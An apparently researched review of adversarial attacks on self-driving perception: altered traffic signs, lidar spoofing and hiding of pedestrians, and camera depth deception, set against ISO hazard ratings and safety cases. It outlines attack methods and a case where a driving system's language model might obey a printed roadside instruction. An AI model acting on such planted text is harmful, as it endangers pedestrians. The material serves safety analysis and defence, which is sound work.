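# Adversarial attacks in hazard analysis and safety cases for autonomous vehicle perception

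## Perception, hazards and safety cases

An autonomous vehicle's perception system is the software that builds a description of the road from sensor readings, usually from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The vehicle steers and brakes according to that description. An adversarial attack on perception is a deliberate attempt to make the description wrong, for example by altering a road sign, firing a laser at the lidar, or putting up printed words that the driving software takes as an instruction. Car makers use hazard analysis to find the ways a vehicle could hurt people, and a safety case to argue that it is acceptably safe. These methods were developed largely to deal with parts that break, and it is far from obvious that they catch an attack in which no part breaks.

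Suppose a driverless car nears a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and a sign beside the road has a printed instruction to proceed. If the car obeys the sign, it drives at the pedestrian, even though every component works and nobody has accessed the car's computers.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. The front camera takes a picture of the crossing. The perception module detects the objects in it, classifies them (pedestrian, car, sign), marks the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. The prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. The planning module chooses a path and speed for the car, here stopping short of the crossing, and the control layer converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

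*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the planner has to treat the output of perception as ground truth, because it has nothing else to check that output against. Even a planner with no flaws will therefore drive into a pedestrian the detector missed.

A detection error in a single image seldom matters, though. A car at 36 km/h travels ten metres a second, so at twenty images a second it moves half a metre between images, and the detector will usually find a missed pedestrian in the next one. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines danger over sequences of frames, where a frame is an image together with its set of labelled boxes. A misperception is a frame whose boxes differ from the truth, and a false negative is a misperception that omits an object that is really there. In one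 example pattern, at least 30% of the moments in a drive contain a false negative within 20 metres of the car. An attack that fools the detector for a single frame would fall well short of that threshold.

Newer systems blur the chain. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, describes end-to-end models, in which a single neural network maps sensor data to actions or planned trajectories and handles perception, prediction and planning together. Some designs add a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published an outline of such a system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). There the picture of the crossing takes two routes at once:

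- A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and quickly produces a list of objects.
- A vision-language model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, works from the camera data and interprets the scene. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle ahead: the lanes may be physically clear, but the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around.

A "world decoder" takes in both results, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the language model supplies only high-level "hints", because such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

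The printed sign would affect each design differently. A modular car typically sorts signs into a fixed list of types. A home-made "proceed" sign matches none of them, and the detector still boxes the pedestrian, so the car most likely stops. In a car built like Waymo's, the language model may well read the words and pass on a bad hint, but the fast route still detects the pedestrian and the validation layer should reject a path through them. If a language model did all the planning, with no second route or output check, a misreading would directly affect braking. The protection in the second case is plausible but unconfirmed, because the design is known from Waymo's own posts, and neither explains how the decoder weighs a hint against a detected pedestrian.

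### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a learned model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, reserves the term for changes that people cannot perceive and lists objects built to fool the system separately. The distinction is loose on the road, where a sticker on a sign is visible to anyone but works as long as passers-by take it for dirt or graffiti.

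Learned classifiers are vulnerable to small, coordinated changes in their input partly because they add up so many numbers. In the simplest classifier, the score for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most a small amount ε can lower the score by ε Σ |wᵢ| by changing every pixel in the direction that reduces it. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about six million numbers. If the weights are of similar size, the coordinated change moves the score roughly 2,500 times as far as random noise of the same strength, because the noise mostly cancels. Real networks are more complex, but they often respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work. Training adds a second weakness. No one specifies what a pedestrian looks like, so the training procedure keeps whatever patterns predict the label, including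 fine textures that people never notice, and an attacker can alter the texture without changing the shape. Molloy and McDermid add that such models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data, so a wrong answer may not have a low confidence score.

The sign at the crossing is unusual in this family because nothing on it is hidden. A human driver reads the same words as the model, but also knows that a placard has no authority over a pedestrian.

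*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where an attacker can interfere with this process. The first is the scene, which an attacker can change with marks on the road surface that mislead lane detection, patterns projected onto signs, or clothing designed to confuse a detector. The second is the sensor, where an attacker can inject a false signal. A laser can add objects to a lidar's data or erase them, and infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference can disturb a camera. The third is the vehicle's computers. In one such attack, malicious firmware rewrote incoming sensor data and caused emergency braking or collisions in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Only attacks on the scene and the sensor signal count as physical adversarial attacks, since neither requires access to the computers.

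A wrong perception output does not always lead to a crash. Curran and colleagues criticize research on these attacks for measuring success in incompatible ways and seldom establishing whether the car would do anything dangerous. *SoK* (2025), another survey, traces the steps from attack to collision. In one of its entries, an attacker projects an image patch in a dark environment, which slows the camera's object detection. If the system trusts the camera over its other sensors, this leads to false detections, which can cause a planning error and then a collision, depending on the scenario. Each step has its own condition, and a defender needs to block only one step to prevent the collision. An attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attack produced the output the attacker wanted) normally covers only the first steps, so it should not be read as a crash rate.

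### Hazards and their ratings

Safety engineers start instead with the injury. In ordinary engineering usage, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles, narrows this to potential sources of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour", as quoted in *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean page of the standard's terms. In the crossing example, the hazard in the ordinary sense is the car driving into an occupied crossing, and the sign is a possible cause.

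The standard's procedure for hazards is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers first pair each hazard with an operating situation to get a "hazardous event". The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a dark, winding country road. The engineers then rate the event on three scales.

Severity is how bad the injury could be. Exposure is how often the operating situation arises, which for the crossing means how often the car meets pedestrians there, not how often anybody puts up a sign. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) includes people outside the vehicle among them, which matters for a driverless car because nobody sits ready at the brake and the pedestrian may be the only person able to react.

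| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

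Each scale also has a class 0, and an event in class 0 on any scale is not rated. For other events, the three classes together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The level determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures developers must apply. Events below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and the standard requires no special safety measures for them.

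Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, print the full table of combinations, which reduces to a sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event rated S3, E4 and C3 is therefore ASIL D. If a driver could easily prevent the harm, C3 would become C1 and the event would drop to B. In their examples, unintended airbag deployment is rated D, failure of a front or rear-view camera B, and loss of both rear lights A. They expect automation to raise the ratings of some systems, because drivers will be less able to step in.

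### Safety cases

A safety case is the document in which a developer argues that the finished system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has three kinds of content. A claim is a statement about the system, the argument gives the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence is whatever the argument finally rests on, such as test results. A much simplified case for pedestrians at crossings could run to four lines:

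- **Claim:** the car stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is on it.
- **Argument:** the planner stops for every pedestrian the detector reports, so it is enough that the detector reports each one in time and to within 50 cm of the true position.
- **Evidence:** the detector met that requirement in tests covering the light, weather and roads in which the car will operate.
- **Assumption:** the camera, planner and brakes work as designed.

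The stopping rule and the 50 cm figure come from earlier work on pedestrian detectors that Salay and colleagues discuss. They focus on the second line, where the argument moves from the whole car to one component. They cite a published template with a top-level claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence, and a component-level claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template gives no argument linking the component-level claim to the top-level one.

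Their remedy is to put a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and to split that limit into parts which engineers can test. For a single type of scenario the split is roughly

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misperception pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both).

The first factor is how often the car approaches the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The second is how often the detector then loses the pedestrian for long enough to matter, and the third is how often that leads to a collision. Engineers add up the results for every scenario and compare the total with the target.

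For accidents, this is a clear improvement on an unexplained 87%. An attack undermines the middle factor because engineers estimate it from frames recorded in normal operation, while an attacker looks for a frame that fails and then alters the road scene to produce it. A misperception that occurs once in a million approaches in normal traffic could occur on nearly every approach to an altered sign while the sign stays up, in every passing car that runs the same software.

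The printed command is even more awkward. The detector may box the pedestrian correctly in every frame, and so make no misperception by Salay and colleagues' definition, but the car may still drive on because another part of the system gave the sign's words too much weight. All four lines of the simplified safety case could look sound until somebody asked whether the planner stops for every pedestrian the detector reports.

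### Faults, insufficiencies and threats

Automotive engineering separates three causes of harm and has a standard for each. ISO 26262 covers faults, which are things wrong inside the system, such as a failed memory chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies, where the specification or performance was inadequate from the start even though nothing has broken. For example, a sensor may be unable to pick out an obstacle under certain lighting. The lighting is then a triggering condition, the feature of the scene that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, covers threats, which are possible attacks by someone who means to interfere with the vehicle, for instance by reaching its braking computer over a wireless link.

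These boundaries may still change. ISO has a third edition of ISO 26262 in draft, and in October 2025 it registered work on a new edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

The sign at the crossing is a deliberate act that changes what the car sees without breaking anything or entering a computer, and it fits none of the three neatly. The car has no fault in the usual sense, because its components do what their developers built them to do. Its tendency to obey a placard looks like an insufficiency, with the sign as the triggering condition, but a person chose when to put up the sign, which is not true of low sun or heavy rain. That intent suggests cybersecurity, but the typical attacker there breaks into something, while this one needed only a printer and a post.

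## Altered traffic signs, in the laboratory and on production cars

Traffic signs are easy to attack because anyone can walk up to them. Published tests cover systems from image classifiers that researchers built themselves to cars on sale, and report success rates from 100% down to a few per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in the systems tested and in how researchers defined success.

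### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, causing an image classifier to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Their main difficulty was that a car's camera photographs a sign from constantly changing distances and angles, and a pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail in the next.

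Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for a single pattern that works in many photographs at once. In outline, it searches for the change δ to the sign's surface that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × size(δ) + printing error(δ) + average over views of loss(δ, view)

The first term keeps the alteration small, and the number λ sets the weight of this term. The second penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The loss in the third term falls as the classifier's output gets closer to "speed limit 45". The average covers photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as artificially cropped, brightened and tilted copies. Without this averaging, the pattern would probably fail as the car moved. The researchers also confined the change to patches that look like graffiti.

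Computing the loss requires full access to the classifier, which the researchers had because they built both targets themselves. LISA-CNN is a small network that sorts American signs into 17 types and classifies 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is a classifier of German signs, retrained with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and its accuracy is 95.7%.

In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road test, they fixed a phone camera to a car, drove towards the sign from about 76 metres at up to 32 km/h, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame of the video. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted and had classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

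| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary test | Road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no result given |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed at five of the 15 positions, all within about three metres of the sign. These failures add little safety, because a car that first recognizes a stop sign at three metres cannot stop in time at any normal speed.

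The high rates depended partly on the researchers having cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong answer in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and any wrong answer in 90% and 100% respectively. The vehicle only carried the phone and did not act on the results. Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers show simple stickers trick self driving cars* (2017) quotes the researchers' statement in their FAQ that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". At least one later account, the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), omits that caution and states that the sign can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint".

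### The objection from moving cameras

Shortly before the sticker paper appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would fail against a moving car, because the car photographs a sign many times as it approaches. If an alteration works only within a narrow range of distances, the software reads most of the pictures correctly, and a majority vote over recent frames gives the right answer.

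They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which has to find a sign in the whole scene before labelling it, whereas a classifier only labels a picture that has already been cropped. They altered images of stop signs with three older methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them. With the alteration that worked best at half a metre, YOLO found the altered sign 45% as often as the unaltered one at that distance, but 96% as often at a metre and a half. They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln MKZ with a camera on the windscreen. In one sequence, the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest.

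This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints, so an attack had few detections to prevent. Lu and colleagues also conceded that their attack on detectors wasted effort on outputs that did not matter. Most importantly, unlike RP2, none of the three methods was designed to make a pattern work at several distances.

For *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues then ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the sticker researchers' own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as the genuine ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the stickers had fooled the sign classifiers partly because the images were cropped by hand, which removes most of the change in size and slant that a moving camera produces. A detector also never places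 its boxes exactly, so an adversarial pattern lands in a slightly different part of the box each time. And the two classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker needs to change fewer pixels. The group concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector.

That stood for about two months, until Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017). They also made physical objects that fooled both detectors, although their method needed large changes to the image. The sticker researchers wrote *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) the same month, and Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved RP2 fooled YOLO without cropping.

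Detectors can be fooled, but later work better supports the broader point about moving cars. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully designed ones. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested attacks on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), attacks that made the detector fail more than 70% of the time could still leave the driving unaffected.

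### Four production cars

Manufacturers keep the sign-reading networks in production cars private, so an attacker cannot compute the loss. This obstacle hardly figured in the 2017 dispute. Attackers usually get around it by designing the sign to fool a public network, called a surrogate, and hoping that the attack transfers, meaning that it also fools the car's network.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success of this sort, with printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. However, tests like it covered a single vehicle model, which the researchers sometimes did not name. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports what it describes as the first large-scale measurement on commercial systems. Wang, Xie and colleagues presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security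 Symposium in 2025.

The researchers tested four car models, which they estimate account for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They published a list of five, including one decoy, so that readers could not work out which car had which weakness. They altered a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign using three published attacks: SIB, FTE and a version of RP2 adapted to detectors. YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN served as surrogates. They ran all the tests outdoors on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to confirm that lighting conditions stayed similar.

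The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the cars, in which an alteration to a genuine sign keeps the car from recognizing it. The success rate over 30 combinations was 6.67%, but one car failed to recognize the stop sign in all three runs.

Most of the attacks did not transfer to most of the cars, which supports much of the early scepticism. But an attack from the academic literature was completely reliable against one function of one car, even though nobody had designed it for that car.

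### What sign memory changes

While testing, Wang and colleagues noticed that commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have recognized it and keep the result until it is no longer needed, for instance until the car has passed the sign. They call this spatial memorization. It helps in ordinary driving when a lorry blocks the view of a sign just after the camera has picked it up.

Hiding a sign is harder when the car remembers the signs it detects. One correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign, so the attacker has to suppress every detection from the moment the sign comes into range. Memory makes an appearing attack easier, because one false reading is enough for the car to store a sign that is not there.

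A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the car takes n separate looks at a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds in each look with probability p. If a single detection is enough to store a sign, then

P(genuine sign stays hidden throughout) = pⁿ

P(false sign gets stored) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 independent frames, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames keeps it hidden for the whole approach only 12% of the time, while a false sign that registers in 10% of frames enters memory 88% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since an attack that works in one will often work in the next, so the true gap is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of memory and applied it to results from academic detectors. They found that success rates for hiding and appearing attacks differed by at least 93.8 percentage points in some cases,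 and that the usual rates, which ignore memory, can be off by about 50 points.

A manufacturer could require more detections before the car stores a sign, which would protect against false signs but make hiding attacks easier. If the car in the example needed five detections out of 20, the false sign would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 88%, but the hiding attack would succeed 96% of the time instead of 12%. No threshold protects well against both attacks at these detection rates.

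The 2017 argument about repeated looks therefore holds when an attacker is trying to hide a genuine sign. Memory strengthens the argument, because the car no longer has to be right in most frames. With a false sign, repeated looks help the attacker, because each one is another chance to fool the car.

UC Irvine (2025) blurred this difference in its press release, which announced that low-cost attacks can make signs undetectable to some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. The tests on cars support the first claim, but the figures for nonexistent signs came from the academic detectors and the memory model.

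### False signs on two more cars

In a later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) put false signs in front of production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image-generating model to design pictures that look like advertising logos or street art but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the four-car study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

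The team drove two cars from leading brands past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays. A run counted as a success if the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or, in a further test, a "Children Crossing" sign. Because the cars store signs in memory, the team drove away after each run and checked that the memory had cleared. The overall success rate was 97%.

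The contrast with 6.67% has at least two likely causes. False signs are the easier attack on a car with sign memory, and DiffSign transfers far better than the older attacks. Ma and colleagues showed the difference in transfer by pasting the designs into photographs and running eight detectors on them. SIB scored 98.6% on the detector it was designed against, 20.4% on Faster R-CNN and less than 7% on the other six. DiffSign scored between 42% and 100%, and the detector it was designed against was not among those it fooled most often. The 2017 doubts about transfer were reasonable for the attacks of the time and for some later ones, but poor transfer is not a fixed property of sign attacks.

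This may be partly because people and detectors rely on different features of a sign. When Ma and colleagues left the lettering out of their stop-sign designs, only 19% of human viewers saw a stop sign, but the detector still detected one in 82% of images. Driving models that do read the words are vulnerable to a different attack. Of 121 participants, 41% thought the DiffSign images were likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise was only partly convincing to people.

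At night, the stop-sign version in this study registered in only 47.8% of video frames, down from 85.4% in sunshine. The researchers estimated that it would still succeed on every approach, because a car with sign memory does not need to register the sign in most frames. They did not repeat the test on the two production cars at night.

They recorded only a symbol on a display in those cars, so whether either car would have braked is unknown. To test braking, Ma and colleagues used a simulator with a complete driving system. The simulated car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with the older attacks. Range seems to explain the difference. In physical tests with one detector, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres, but SIB worked only from about 15, which leaves little time to influence the car's decisions.

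### What a safety engineer can infer

A risk assessment should not scale down laboratory success rates by comparing them with the rates on production cars. The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of road frames, about 13 times the 6.67% success rate of hiding attacks on production cars, but the two tests measured different things. The higher figure counts single frames, with a known classifier and hand-cropped images, while the lower one comes from approaches by complete cars whose networks the attackers had never seen. For false signs, the rate was higher on production cars, with DiffSign averaging 83.3% in its physical tests on academic detectors and 97% on the two cars.

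It is more useful to ask which parts of the real situation a laboratory test left out, and distance is often one of them. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a new defence by attaching printed patches to a real 35 mph sign. Ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and classifiers with the new training did so in 12 of 16. That is a real improvement, but the camera was never more than 4.6 metres from the sign. Hard braking from 36 km/h takes about seven metres, so a car would have to decide whether to slow down well before it came within 4.6 metres of the sign.

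*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres, using a rotating display that emits infrared light, which people cannot see. With the display running in front of a real stop sign or 30 km/h sign, the classifiers gave wrong answers at every distance tested. With its lights off, they read the 30 km/h sign correctly every time. The sign itself would look normal after an attack, which matters for investigating an incident. Like the sticker study, this one used research classifiers, so it leaves the same gap in the evidence about production cars.

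The classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became standard targets for later attacks. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), no earlier study had tested such baselines on data other than their own or compared them with general-purpose networks under attack. A high attack success rate against one of them may therefore be due as much to the small network as to the attack.

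An average over several cars is flawed in a different way, because it assumes the attacker picks a car and a sign design at random. A real attacker can look for a pair that works. If two combinations in thirty always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is 6.67%, but an attacker who knows which two work will succeed every time. Even a low average can mean many failures on the road. Suppose 2,000 cars a day pass a junction, and one in twenty is a model that always misses the altered stop sign. The average failure rate is 5%, and 100 cars a day miss the sign until somebody replaces it. Many of those cars will have a driver who notices. A driverless car won't, though it may have a map of where the stop signs are.

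The average success rate also depends on which signs are tested. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign was the hardest of five kinds of change, probably because the two look different. A manufacturer that pooled its results for stop signs and speed limit signs could miss a weakness that affects only one of them.

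Success rates measured over a few runs are more uncertain than they appear. If an attack fails in all three of three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds in all three, the rate could be as low as about 37%, and even ten successes in ten runs only put it above 74%. Three failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a car resists altered signs, and that evidence becomes weaker when someone publishes an attack that transfers better.

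None of these rates can be used directly as the probability of misperception in a safety case like the one for the pedestrian detector. An engineer needs the worst rate found for the manufacturer's own vehicle and current software, measured over whole approaches, with the memory cleared between runs. Even that rate is only the chance of failure once an altered sign is in place. The tests do not measure how often someone will put one up, which must be estimated separately. They also do not settle whether an altered sign counts as a triggering condition under ISO 21448.

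Hidden and false signs also need separate entries in the hazard analysis because they lead to different accidents. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, where sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. An analysis that considers only missed signs would leave out false-sign attacks, which sign memory makes easier.

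## False and hidden obstacles in lidar, camera and depth data

Attacks on obstacle detection can make a car detect a vehicle that is not there or miss a pedestrian who is, whereas an altered sign gives it the wrong rule to follow. Lidar, single cameras and stereo cameras determine distance in different ways, so an attacker can manipulate something different in each. The usual defence is to fit the car with several kinds of sensor, so that an attack on one leaves the others working. How well this protects the car depends on how it combines their data.

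### Lidar and the timing of pulses

A lidar fires a short laser pulse, times the echo and converts the time t into a distance, d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds. The lidar fires in many directions to build a "point cloud", in which a detector looks for the shapes of cars and people. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), the receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is active. An attacker with a laser of the right wavelength can therefore make the lidar record a false time.

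To add a false object, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire, because a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres. Early attacks, nearly all on the Velodyne VLP-16 lidar, placed about 10 false points in 2017 and 200 by 2020. With so few points, attackers had to find patterns that exploited weaknesses in the detector. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the optics and electronics and placed more than 6,000. A nearby car takes only about 2,000 points, so an attacker could reproduce its shape directly instead of relying on those weaknesses.

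They then tried newer lidars and could no longer place false points precisely. Many of these lidars vary the interval between pulses. Others send pulses in pairs with a particular gap, a "fingerprint", and ignore echoes that lack it. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, but they also disrupt an attacker's timing. On the Livox Horizon, the varying interval can shift a false point by 45 metres. Of the seven lidars in this comparison, only the VLP-16 allowed the researchers to place a shape of their choice.

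To estimate the effect on object detection, Sato and colleagues applied the measured errors to recorded scenes and ran five detectors on them. Without random timing, the attack produced a false car in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the detector. With random timing, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered at least as much. The PointPillars detector reported the false car in 16% of cases after training on Waymo's dataset and in 100% after training on the nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version could recognize a car from as few as 10 scattered points, which probably helps it detect distant traffic but also makes the attack easy.

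Hiding an object takes less precision, although one older method needed exact timing. *You Can't See Me* (2022) moved an obstacle's points so close to the lidar that the software discarded them as unreliable. Sato and colleagues introduced a cruder method, high-frequency removal, which floods the receiver with strong pulses. The lidar records these instead of the real echoes, which scatters the object's points at random distances. At a million pulses a second, another attack pulse always arrives within a microsecond, so a false point can land anywhere up to 150 metres away.

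Random timing gives little protection against a flood of laser pulses. In one outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. Fingerprinting worked better, as the attack removed 5,358 points on the VLP-16 but only 113 on the Hesai XT32, which checks for paired pulses. It removed only 28 on the Ouster OS1-32, but mainly because the researchers had no laser diode that matched its unusual wavelength, so this figure is poor evidence that the design is secure.

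### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

These attacks were all at short range, and earlier attacks on moving lidars had not gone beyond 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds the lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor and fires two wide laser beams at it from up to 110 metres away. The paper also describes a way round fingerprinting. A faster stream of pulses is more likely to match the secret gap by chance, but it overheats the laser. An adaptive version of the attack avoids this by firing only while the lidar is scanning the target, which keeps the laser off for up to 97% of the time.

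A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds. The table gives the results at 60 km/h, a speed at which a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The researchers used the ordinary attack on the Horizon, which has random timing, and the adaptive attack on the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting.

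| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Horizon results are strong because the detector found the pedestrian reliably without the attack and almost never during it, until it was too late to brake. The AT128 results are harder to interpret at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate is no evidence that the laser had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate to their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's pulses and trigger the attack.

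They also attacked a small driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it hit the mock car at 5 km/h, a speed the researchers had chosen to protect their equipment. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. The false wall required a lidar with a predictable firing pattern, and the vehicle carried an older model that had one. Nobody has reported the same test on a commercial robotaxi, and the researchers note that such cars may have countermeasures.

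A flooded lidar produces a patch of random points unlike any normal road scene, so Sato and colleagues expect software to recognize it easily. The planner could then slow down and treat the patch as unknown instead of empty. Recovering the hidden pedestrian is much harder, because the point cloud no longer holds the information. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore works from the full light signal that the lidar records before reducing it to points.

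Other defences try to exclude false pulses. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which used false points to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, found that randomized pulses are effective against this kind of injection. The lidar chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* picks new random parameters for every shot, on the assumption that an attacker may know the design but cannot predict the next choice. But more elaborate pulse fingerprints need more pulses, and so more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes.

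These defenses might not stop an attack that uses mirrors, because the reflected pulses are the lidar's own and carry the right fingerprint. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) deceived a lidar with mirrors alone. A mirror sends the pulse in another direction, so the lidar may receive no echo from the mirror itself, or may receive an echo from another object and place it in the wrong location. The tests covered one family of spinning lidars, at low speed and in clear, dry weather, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a fast road.

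### Flat figures and a single camera

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. A person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres fills the same part of the image as an 85-centimetre picture of a person at 10 metres. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls depth estimation from one camera "fundamentally ill-posed". Software has to estimate distance using patterns learned in training, or assumptions such as a flat road and objects of known size. A flat picture of a person can fit those assumptions if it is the right size and in the right place.

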